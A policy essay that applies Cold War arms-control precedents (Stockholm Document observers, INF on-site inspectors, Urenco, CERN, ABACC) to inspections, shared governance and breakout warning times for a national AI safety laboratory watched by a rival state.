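European states worked out detailed rules for observers during the Cold War. According to a history of the measures by the OSCE, the European security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki process, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required early notice of exercises with 25,000 or more troops but left the invitation of observers optional. The same 35 states made the rules much stricter in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). A state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. If the exercise had at least 17,000 troops, it also had to invite two observers from each of the other states. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Western experts expected the Warsaw Pact to announce about 80 exercises a year, with 10 to 15 open to observers.

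The host of an exercise had to give the observers a map and daily briefings, show them the main combat units and, where possible, let them talk to commanders and soldiers. It could keep them out of restricted sites and check their binoculars. Larger exercises required longer notice. A state could hold one with more than 40,000 troops only if the calendar issued the year before had listed it, and one with more than 75,000 only if the state had announced it two years ahead.

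The Stockholm Document also gave every state the right to inspect an area in another state whose compliance it doubted. The other state had to agree, even if it disputed the reasons. It had to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36. Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours in the area, on the ground or in the air, with their own maps, cameras and dictaphones, and their report went to all 35 states. To limit the burden, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. The United States first used this right in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

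The Vienna Document, a series of agreements that began in 1990, built on these rules and lowered the thresholds. The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* explains that the 2011 version requires states to give notice of exercises with more than 9,000 troops and to invite observers to those with 13,000 or more. Exercises with 300 tanks or 500 armoured combat vehicles also require observers, according to War on the Rocks.

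### 12,700 troops

In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise called Zapad ("West"). They declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold for inviting observers. NATO (2017) gives the breakdown as 10,200 troops in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia, with about 250 tanks, also below the limit. Belarus notified the other states on 2 August, 43 days before the start, according to Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus*. The Russian part was too small to require notice. TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* gives Moscow's position that an exercise of this size did not oblige it to invite anyone.

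Few people outside Russia and Belarus believed the official figure of 12,700 troops. The Helsinki Commission (2018), a US government body, reports that Western officials suspected the figure had been chosen to avoid a full observation mission. The Strategist put the true total at about 48,000, and some Western leaders had predicted up to 100,000. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* calls that prediction massively exaggerated and the Russian claim false. Part of the disagreement was over whom to count. ZOiS's *Postscript to Zapad-2017* points out that National Guard, security service and support units accompanied the exercise without belonging to the active forces, though it also describes the real number as almost certainly higher than 12,700.

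NATO officials suspected the organisers of Zapad of splitting one exercise into several parts, according to Romeo Squared's *Russia denies access for observers to Zapad 2017* (2017). This could keep each part below the Stockholm Document's thresholds, which applied to a "single activity" under a "single operational command". NATO officials also complained, DW reports, that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. By contrast, the American-led exercise Saber Guardian, also in 2017, involved about 25,000 troops and admitted observers.

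RFE/RL (2017) reported that Belarus invited observers from seven countries, but that NATO said such efforts fell short. An inspection on demand would have helped only a little, because four people with 48 hours in one area could not have counted troops at six training ranges in two countries.

A laboratory can split a training run even more easily than an army can split an exercise. Suppose the host promises to invite observers to every run of 10^25 FLOP or more. The laboratory declares five runs of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, each 2% below the threshold, and starts each later run from the previous run's weights. After about ten weeks it has a model trained with 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the full cap, and no foreign observer has seen any of the training. A rule that adds up all the computation behind a model would count the five as one run, but only if the laboratory admits that they are connected.

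The host could instead invite observers whenever the laboratory's total training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP within any 90 days, however many runs it declares. In the example, the observers would arrive at the start of the second run. Observers would be at a busy laboratory for much of the year, which some hosts will find too much. The rival also needs a few visits that do not depend on any threshold.

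Urgent experiments need a separate rule. The Stockholm Document required no advance notice of exercises that came as a surprise to the troops involved, and it required observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. A safety laboratory may also need to start work without notice, for example to retrain a new model that suddenly behaves dangerously. In 72 hours the example laboratory performs 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the suggested allowance for further training. The rival could probably accept unannounced work on this scale a few times a year, but not every week.

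### Thirteen years at a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by letting inspectors live at the site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that the United States kept thirty inspectors beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, where they watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah.

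The Americans worried about permitted work that resembled banned work. The factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked much alike from outside. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not enter the factory. They could stop any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, measure its load and X-ray it, and they could open as many as eight missile canisters a year. Even these narrow rights caused friction. In March 1990 the factory shipped several missiles while the two governments were still arguing about how to operate the X-ray machine.

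The United States had no factory with the same problem, so the Soviet Union received access to the plant at Magna where Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. The INF inspections ended in 2001. American inspectors remained at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, until December 2009.

Posting observers at the gate works for a missile factory because missiles have to leave by truck. At an AI lab, it would do little to allay the suspicion that models go to the armed forces, because someone could carry the weights out on a drive in their pocket. But observers could watch for chips coming in. A host that wanted to expand from 5,000 accelerators to 20,000 would have to bring in several hundred heavy racks. Observers at the loading bay would probably notice within days and could warn the rival while the hardware was still in boxes.

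### Nuclear experiments that are not tests

In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium that cannot sustain a chain reaction. The United States conducts these experiments in tunnels in Nevada to check that its ageing weapons still work. It considers them compatible with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. Foreign governments largely have to trust that the experiments comply, because distant instruments cannot reliably distinguish one from a very small nuclear explosion in the same tunnel.

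The United States is therefore in a similar position to a host that wants to show its safety research is not something worse. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said in Vienna that the United States was open to working with others on reciprocal observation, in which each side would bring radiation detectors to the other's experiments. A chain reaction releases neutrons and gamma rays, so a detector outside the vessel can show whether one took place without revealing the shape of the plutonium or the purpose of the measurement.

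The offer came when relations were already poor, and no reciprocal observation seems to have followed. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons because other countries were doing so, and his energy secretary then said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. In February 2026 an American official accused China of having conducted a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the test ban's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Such disputes might have been easier to settle if the governments had spent the previous years taking measurements at one another's sites.

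AI training gives off no signal as distinctive as the neutrons that help inspectors detect nuclear material. Observers with a power meter can help to confirm that no training is under way, but only much more intrusive access will help them judge what a permitted run is for.

### The evaluators that AI companies let in

Some AI companies began to admit resident outsiders in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he leads, to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from the non-profit METR had started work by mid-October.

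The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees received company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic excluded a few categories of information, including customer data, legal advice and the architecture of its models. It reasoned that METR also works with other companies, that a leak of the architecture would be damaging, and that evaluators rarely need it. The six work separately from the rest of METR. Anthropic can't veto their publications, but it can demand redactions within set categories and makes the final decision about what falls within them. METR may tell the public how much access it had.

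OpenAI's terms, announced in November for four organisations, are stricter. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each evaluator, decides on every request for more access and forbids publication of results about models it has not released. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment for six people over four months. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar them from publishing what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry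 it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered Amodei's September essay with three objections: METR's staff have close social ties to the company, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. The definition of independence Anthropic published a month later rules out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges's objections are fair, but the evaluators can still be useful. In October 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report under older terms that gave the company a veto. 春夏冬 reports that METR agreed the risk of catastrophe from misbehaving models was low, but attributed this mainly to the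 models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic had not published that explanation itself, and it removed nothing from the review.

Admitting a rival's official would be very different from admitting an evaluator such as METR. A company chooses an evaluator that broadly shares its interest in safe models, and it can end the arrangement. A national laboratory would have to accept someone who reports to a foreign government, which might use what it learns to catch up or to plan an attack. Their questions would differ too, since METR wants to know whether a model might deceive its users and the rival wants to know whether the air force has a copy. Beijing would learn little about military use from an American non-profit's favourable report, however honest the evaluators were.

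Governments may soon play a larger role in choosing evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A publicly funded evaluator would still answer to the host's side, but a treaty could borrow some of the companies' terms, such as exclusions agreed in advance, a team that works separately from its colleagues, and the right to say publicly what the host refused to show.

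### One visit, from request to report

Suppose the host and the rival have agreed on six short-notice visits a year, with the time limits in the Stockholm Document. The example laboratory has finished the training run declared in its register and should now only be testing models. From 1 to 9 June 2027, the power meter records a pattern of power use typical of a large training run. Nine days at full capacity would use 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the allowance for further training, and the register has no entry for such a run.

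At 9 a.m. on Monday 14 June, the rival requests a visit, citing the meter reading. The host replies that engineers had replaced faulty network switches and were testing the new ones under load. The host still has to admit the inspectors, though it may believe this explanation settles the matter. Four inspectors land on Tuesday evening and reach the laboratory on Wednesday morning.

Foreign observers work under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the observers' question if it finds another way to answer that question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a host cover equipment, log off computers and offer inspectors a random choice of rooms. For the lab, the two governments have agreed on the following rules.

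| | The inspectors may | The host may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| See | Every room that could hold a rack, with the screens off | The inside of the room that stores the weights |
| Measure | Power on any cable; the number and type of accelerators | Network traffic |
| Copy | Totals from the job log, and photographs that both sides have checked | Code, data, weights and full logs |
| Report | Their findings, and every request that the host refused | Technical details in categories settled in advance |

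The inspectors leave their phones at the door. They use a type of power meter that both sides have examined. The host supplies two, and the inspectors choose one to use and take the other home to dismantle, so the host would risk being caught if it tampered with either.

Two inspectors count the accelerators. The laboratory has 2,500 servers with eight accelerators each, and nobody can open them all in 48 hours, so they pick 60 at random. If 5% of the servers contained something other than the declared hardware, they would find at least one with a probability of

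1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

The observers also want to know what is in a locked room. The host won't open it but lets them meter its power cable. The room draws 5 kilowatts, which is enough to run about three accelerators but not a cluster.

The other two inspectors read the job log for June. The laboratory had filed a digital fingerprint of the log each day, so they can confirm that nobody has rewritten it since. The log does list a network test. They choose five engineers from the duty roster and interview them separately, with a host official present. Then they ask the laboratory to repeat the test for an hour, and their meter shows the same rhythm as in June. They also ask for the test program. The host refuses because the code would reveal the cluster's network layout, and offers the switch supplier's receipts instead.

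The inspectors leave on Friday morning. Ten days later both governments receive their report, in which they state that the number of accelerators was correct, the log was unchanged, the power record was consistent with a network test, and the host refused one request. The host can attach a reply but cannot edit the findings. The report does not prove that there was no training, since a host that cheated carefully could have written a false log in June and designed a test to match it. But its engineers would have had to tell the same story, and it would have had to prepare all this before knowing that anyone would ask.

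The inspectors never have access to the model's weights. They have no login, the storage room stays shut, and nothing electronic leaves the building except the sealed spare meter and the checked photographs. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP might have 400 billion weights, which fill 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. A twenty-page typed report holds about 50 kilobytes, so it would take about 16 million of them to hold all the weights. Methods are harder to protect, because an inspector can remember a good idea without writing anything down.

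### Observers as spies

A host's security service will object that the rival will send intelligence officers, and it is probably right. A government that can place four people inside a foreign AI laboratory has good reason to choose some who know what to look for, and the inspections in Iraq in the 1990s showed that inspectors' findings can be used for purposes other than disarmament. The visitors also meet the laboratory's staff, some of whom they may later try to recruit. Inspectors under the Stockholm Document had diplomatic immunity, so a host that caught one spying could expel him but not prosecute him.

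Honest observers can leak secrets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and systematically probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses. An observer team that stores its notes in a poorly protected office back home could expose the laboratory's secrets to third countries as well as to the rival. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who learned something valuable could profit from it by changing jobs, without committing espionage, so the host would want to ban such moves for several years.

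The usual reply is to make the visits reciprocal. If the host's own people may visit a comparable laboratory in the rival's country, the host gains information as well as losing it, and each side has something to lose if it abuses its access. The precedent of Magna shows that the two sites do not have to be alike. But even with equal rights, the country with better methods has more to lose from an exchange of visits, so a host that believes it is ahead may refuse.

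The host can also limit what the visitors learn. It can reject individual inspectors before they travel, provided it cannot reject everyone, and can let neutral technicians take the most sensitive measurements while the rival's officials watch. In the example visit, the rival learns how many accelerators the laboratory has, how much power they use and that some switches have been replaced. It could have guessed most of this from satellite photographs and trade records. The interviews are the weak point because a tired engineer may explain too much, so the host should rehearse them, but not so thoroughly that all five engineers use the same words.

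## Hosting the lab jointly or with allies

Joint or allied hosting goes further than inspection visits because it changes who controls the models and the machines. Inspectors can only ask questions, which the host may decline to answer, while foreign governments that help run the laboratory can block activities such as the next training run.

### Four ways to share a laboratory

The smallest step is to keep the lab national and hire scientists from friendly countries. Several allies could instead own and govern it as a consortium. An international body could run it in a neutral state, or the host could share it directly with the rival.

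| | Who holds the weights | Who approves a run | Who can stop one | Suspicions it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National lab with allied staff | The host | The host | The host; foreign staff can only object or leave | Undeclared large runs, slightly |
| Consortium of allies | The state where the machines stand, under joint rules | A board of members | The board, or any member if decisions are unanimous | Undeclared large runs; military use, if members disagree about it |
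| Neutral state, international body | The body | Its council | The council, or the neutral state by cutting the power | Undeclared large runs, military use, breakout |
| Shared with the rival | Both, each with part of the key | Both together | Either | Undeclared large runs, breakout; military use in part |

Hosting the lab jointly with the rival would only partly resolve concerns about military use, because researchers from both countries would learn from the same models and could pass what they learned to their armed forces. The rival would worry less about falling behind, but other countries might worry more.

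No hosting arrangement does much to reveal a hidden second laboratory, since partners see only the building they share. They might notice if the host's best researchers never worked there, but that would be weak evidence of a second site.

### What allies notice, and whom they tell

Belfield's 2024 paper makes the most developed argument for allied hosting. Belfield compared three ways for Western countries to build frontier AI: private companies, a national project, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies. He ranked the partnership first for peacefulness and the national project last. A rival may fear that one leader will secretly decide on a surprise move, but several governments are harder to persuade. A partnership must also tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much computation and which data it will use. The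 partnership could share some of this information with the rival.

Allies benefit from this more than the rival does. Imagine that the host quietly gives a model to its air force, and that each of four partner governments has a 30% chance of noticing. The probability that at least one notices is

1 − 0.7^4 = 76%

But if a partner that noticed would tell the rival only one time in ten, the probability that the rival hears about it is

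1 − 0.97^4 = 11%

These percentages are invented, and a partner could still protect the rival by objecting to the diversion in private. But a partner will object only if it dislikes the diversion, and an ally that depends on the host for its defence may welcome it.

The rival may also see a joint lab as a bloc pooling its money, chips and scientists. Belfield wants his partnership to have a clear lead over any competing project. He expects the machines to be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, and thinks Washington would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners. China could see this as an American national laboratory with a larger budget.

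### Urenco and the submarine fuel

The uranium-enrichment company Urenco is a long-running example of allied control. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to work together on gas centrifuges, which enrich the uranium. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the shares, and two German utilities hold the rest. The anti-nuclear group WISE reports that the partners agreed to put Germany's pilot plant in the Netherlands for political reasons, so one partner hosted another's plant from the beginning.

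The UK Government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), the founding treaty, puts a Joint Committee above the company. Each government has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee settles questions about safeguards and secrecy, approves the sites of major plants, and decides whether technology may leave the three countries. It can give the company binding instructions but takes no part in daily operations. Governments could similarly vote on an AI lab's large training runs and transfers of model weights, while its scientists choose the experiments.

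Joint control did not stop A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, from stealing centrifuge designs that later served secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the much tighter system that followed. A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, owns the designs and supplies the centrifuges as "black boxes", so the companies that run the plants have no access to the technology inside. The boundary is unclear in a few cases, because safety regulators and the people who build the centrifuges need some classified information.

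An AI laboratory could let partners' staff query a model through an interface while a small team guards the weights. However, researchers who study deception by models often need to examine a model's internal workings, so the line between what partners may access and what stays restricted would be less clear than at an enrichment plant.

In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains why the treaties governing Urenco probably allow this. They forbid the jointly owned company to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but not for submarine reactors. They also forbid members to exploit the technology commercially on their own,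 but a British military plant would not be commercial.

The partners could still block centrifuge supplies through their votes in the Enrichment Technology Company. But the Dutch foreign minister told parliament on the day of the announcement that Urenco was obliged to cooperate, and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. According to an accompanying memo, further details had to stay secret. Germany had made no public statement by July, and the Panel considered a French objection extremely unlikely.

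The partners were fully informed and at least one approved, which is what a rival would fear from an allied AI laboratory. A ban on "weapons" would still allow military planning, code-breaking and surveillance, so the founding agreement should instead exclude all military and intelligence use. It should also cover what members do with the laboratory's methods at home.

### CERN and the plans to copy it

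Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, with a much broader exclusion. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, has a similar rule. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes the institute's declaration that results may serve only peaceful purposes.

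CERN's duty to publish its results helps outsiders check that it does no military work, because secret work would leave gaps in the published record. But CERN can publish freely because its discoveries have few direct military uses. An AI safety lab would have to withhold its model weights and its most dangerous results, so outsiders could not check everything.

Political conflict can end international cooperation even when its purpose is civilian. CERN, for example, ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

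Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ in purpose as well as membership. Some advocates want a general research centre, while others want one devoted to safety or to AI that benefits the public. Belfield proposes a partnership that would train frontier models. He thinks CERN is a poor guide to who should join, because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. He considers a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of theft.

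His preferred model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which the United States leads and its allies belong to three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, how much technology it receives, and when it gets the aircraft. The AI partnership would begin with an agreement on a pilot project and then train one frontier model on jointly bought chips. If that went well, it would buy the next generation of chips and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. It would seek agreements with adversaries only after these four phases of growth.

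Members could use the finished model remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights. Belfield compares the second option to an enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors watching for diversion. Remote use is much easier to defend to a rival worried about military use, who would otherwise have to track every licensed copy.

The European Union has made the most visible moves. Belfield cites a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering a CERN-inspired plan to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", which it called "akin to a CERN for AI". Each gigafactory was to have about 100,000 advanced chips, five times as many as the example laboratory. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual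 institute that pools computing, data and researchers for the use of AI in science. Both schemes serve European industry and research, and neither was meant to give a rival a say over training runs.

### The missile centre that never opened

The United States and Russia once agreed to run a much simpler facility together. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that nobody had told them about. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Three years later Yeltsin and President Clinton agreed to share warnings of missile launches. Their militaries could build on practical experience from a joint venture for the Year 2000 computer problem, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

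The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000) provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, with an American and a Russian head who would have equal rights. The two countries would split the costs equally, and officers from both would work there together. Each side would report the time and place of a launch, the type of missile and where it would probably land, but not which satellite or radar had detected it. Neither country could display its state symbols on the outside wall. The centre was due to open in June 2001.

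The memorandum also barred construction until the governments had agreed who would pay for any damage. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reports that the site was to be a renovated kindergarten. The governments spent years arguing about who would pay for damage and whether Americans working on projects in Russia should pay Russian taxes. They settled both issues for another project in 2006, which raised hopes for the centre. By then the United States wanted to station missile interceptors in Poland, and Russian officials no longer wanted to risk revealing technical details of their warning system.

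The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) records that American officials proposed joint data centres again in 2007 and 2011. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames disputes over liability and taxes for the failure to build the joint centre. Those disputes were the main early obstacle, and they delayed the project until a more serious quarrel, over Russia's annexation of Crimea, led the Pentagon to suspend military contacts with Russia in March 2014.

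Liability would be harder to settle for an AI laboratory. If a jointly trained model got out and disrupted foreign banks, the members would have to divide costs that nobody could have estimated in advance. They should agree on how to share liability, and on taxes and customs duties, before they announce a site.

The centre might also have disappointed its supporters. The Cato Institute objected that Russia might not believe American warning data, and suggested helping Russia improve its own satellites. A laboratory that depended on one member's software for its records could face the same distrust.

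The two countries did have a working channel through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which each has run separately since 1987. The centres exchange messages over a secure line that staff test every two hours, and they sent more than 25,000 notifications under the New START treaty alone. Gottemoeller and Zhukov found the channel still open in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made other contacts sparse. Because each country runs its own office, they don't need to share a building or agree on how to tax a foreign employer. A host and rival could probably set up a similar exchange between two national laboratories long before they could open a joint one.

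### Inspectors from the other side

Argentina and Brazil also kept their nuclear plants under national control, but they created a joint agency to inspect them. In the early 1980s both had enrichment programmes outside full international inspection, and each feared that the other might build a bomb. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met near the border in 1985 and later visited each other's enrichment plants, which had begun as secret projects. On 18 July 1991 their successors established the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, describes ABACC's safeguards as full-scope, meaning that they apply to all nuclear material in both countries.

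Inspectors from Brazil and Argentina check sites in each other's country, but on these missions they work for ABACC. The agency had 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras in 2025. According to Marzo (2021), general rules cover operators' records, measurements, inspections and notice of transfers, while a separate manual sets out the details for each facility. The agency had carried out 1,200 inspections by 2010, according to *ARGENTINA-BRAZIL* (Valente, 2010).

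A host and a rival could found an agency like this for two national AI laboratories. Its inspectors would count chips and read power meters under a manual written for each site. The two countries would agree on the manuals once instead of negotiating every visit. The agency could help with undeclared runs and breakout, but it could not veto a run. The rival would also need a comparable laboratory that it was willing to open to inspection.

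The precedent has two limitations. Argentina and Brazil kept the right to use nuclear power for propulsion, including in submarines, a military exception much like the one in Urenco's treaty. They had also become friendlier before they created the agency. The Asan Institute's *Transparency and Confidence Building in a Nuclear Weapons Free Zone* describes the agency as the result of confidence building between their leaders. Two governments in a hostile race may find it much harder to start with a joint agency.

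### Research that rivals could share

Rivals don't need to share everything a safety laboratory does. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined four areas of research to find the work that would be least risky to share. For each area, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

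Verification rated well as an area for joint work because a method for proving how much computation a training run used does not make the resulting model stronger. If both sides develop the method, they will both understand it and be more likely to trust it. One danger is that a partner could hide a flaw in the tool and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Developing the tool in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce this risk. Chip-based methods are more sensitive because they may require detailed knowledge of each country's hardware.

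Shared protocols also carry little risk, because they mostly contain common knowledge. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident or on what a company's safety plan should contain. States sometimes use such talks to favour their own industries, but they can take part without revealing a model.

Testing is riskier. To find out whether a model could attack a power grid, researchers may have to reveal how their own grid works. They also use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, which a rival could use to improve its own systems. Tests for false or biased answers don't carry these risks.

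Bucknall and colleagues also judged infrastructure harder to share. Partners could misuse or tamper with a shared computing cluster, although each could more easily notice what the other was doing there. The researchers assessed the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later work, so a risky area may still be worth sharing.

The example laboratory could set aside 1,000 of its 20,000 accelerators in a separate building for joint research on verification. At a combined 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, they would need about four years to complete a run at the cap. If both sides trusted the equipment, the building could also be a small version of the mutually verified data centre.

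### A voting rule for the example laboratory

A host that still wants to share decisions about large runs needs a rule for reaching them. In this example, the laboratory is in a neutral state, and its council has five members: the host, the rival, one partner chosen by each, and the neutral state. The cap remains 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Decision | Votes needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run below 10^24 FLOP | None | None |
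| Run from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | None, unless three members object | 7 days |
| Run from 10^25 FLOP to the cap | Four, including the host and the rival | 30 days |
| Run above the cap | Five | 60 days; silence counts as refusal |
| Pausing a run | One, for up to three days, once per run | Immediate |
| Ending a run | Three | 3 days |
| Sending weights elsewhere | Five | 60 days; silence counts as refusal |

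The run in the sample register entry, planned at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would need four votes within the thirty days between its filing and its start. Neither the host nor the rival could end it with only its partner's help, so each would have to persuade the neutral state or a member from the other side. The laboratory saves copies of the model throughout training, so a pause delays the run but loses little work. Even if all five members used their pauses one after another, a 72-day run would take 87 days.

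Stricter voting rules block more honest research. If each member independently approved 95% of harmless runs, a rule requiring any four votes would let through 98% of them, and a unanimous rule would let through only 77%. The rule in the table would let through 90%, or 66% if the rival refused 30% of runs for reasons unrelated to safety. A host might accept that pass rate for a few very large runs but not for everyday experiments, so smaller runs go ahead unless three members object.

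### What could go wrong

Export controls would affect the laboratory before it opened. The United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips, explicitly to protect its lead in AI, so a laboratory shared with China would need an exception to those restrictions. Even if a neutral state hosted the laboratory, the US government could withhold replacements for any chips that came from American companies, which would give it an informal veto outside the laboratory's voting rule. A national laboratory with allied staff would also need legal advice, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

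More partners also mean more people who could steal the weights. Belfield ranks an allied project behind a national one for security, and notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. The members could encrypt stored weights and divide the key so that unlocking them required at least four of the five members. But the accelerators need usable weights during training, and a thief inside the hall might copy them then. The strictest precautions would include intrusive background checks and windowless rooms, which could drive away the researchers the laboratory most needs.

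Members will rarely contribute equally. Urenco's owners hold equal thirds, but CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income. The International Monetary Fund gives larger contributors more votes. Doing the same here would be a mistake, because a host that paid for most of the machines could outvote everyone it was trying to reassure. Each member could instead have one vote, with larger contributors receiving more research time.

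Joint projects can be slow. ITER, the international fusion experiment, is nine years behind schedule, according to Bucknall and colleagues. An AI lab that moved at that pace would study obsolete models. The council could at least let the director start up to three days of urgent safety work immediately and have members review it afterwards.

The hardest problem is that whoever controls the site can seize the machines. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States kept the decisions to itself and denied them the bomb after the war. Under the missile centre's memorandum, each country remained the legal owner of its equipment, and either could withdraw with six months' notice. In six months the example laboratory could complete two runs at its cap and get halfway through a third, so an AI agreement should require the machines to stop as soon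 as a member gives notice.

A state that ignored the agreement and seized all 20,000 accelerators could finish a training run at the cap in 72 days. If the members split the machines equally among four countries, one that seized its own share would need 289 days. But splitting the machines would slow research. In an experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. At that rate, a run at the cap that followed the agreement and used all four sites would take 123 to 166 days, though the slowdown might differ for a much larger model. Four sites would also be harder to inspect than one, and each would hold model weights that its government could take.

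## Keeping the promise and answering doubts

A new government can abandon a compute cap, shut out the inspectors or leave a joint project. The rival will therefore ask how much time it would have between the first sign of such a change and the arrival of a much stronger model. It also needs a way to raise doubts while the limit still holds, since a puzzling meter reading is much more likely than an open breach.

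### From warning to breakout

Suppose the example laboratory, with 20,000 accelerators, has just finished a 72-day training run that used its full cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the host drops the limit. The laboratory can keep training from the saved weights and, after another 72 days, have a model trained with twice the compute the cap allowed. For this comparison, that model counts as breakout, and the warning period begins when the rival learns that the limit is ending.

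Whether the rival gets more than 72 days depends on what the host has to do first. A leader can withdraw a political pledge or an executive order in a day. A legislature usually takes longer to repeal a statute, say three months. Many arms control treaties require six months' notice of withdrawal. If the laboratory has only 5,000 accelerators, the host must buy and connect 15,000 more. xAI assembled the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus cluster in 122 days, so four months seems a fair guess for this expansion. The small cluster would perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, and the enlarged one would need another 42 days to finish the computation. The same calculation applies if the host and three partners each hold 5,000 accelerators and the host seizes its share.

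| What holds the limit in place | Days of warning if the host follows the rules for leaving | Days of warning if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Political pledge or executive order, 20,000 accelerators | 72 | 72 |
| Statute, 20,000 accelerators | 162 | 72 |
| No legal commitment, 5,000 accelerators | 164 | 164 |
| Treaty with six months' notice, 20,000 accelerators | 255 | 72 |
| The same treaty, 5,000 accelerators and no purchases during the notice | 347 | 164 |
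| Partners who must consent, 5,000 accelerators in each of four countries | No limit until they agree | 164 |

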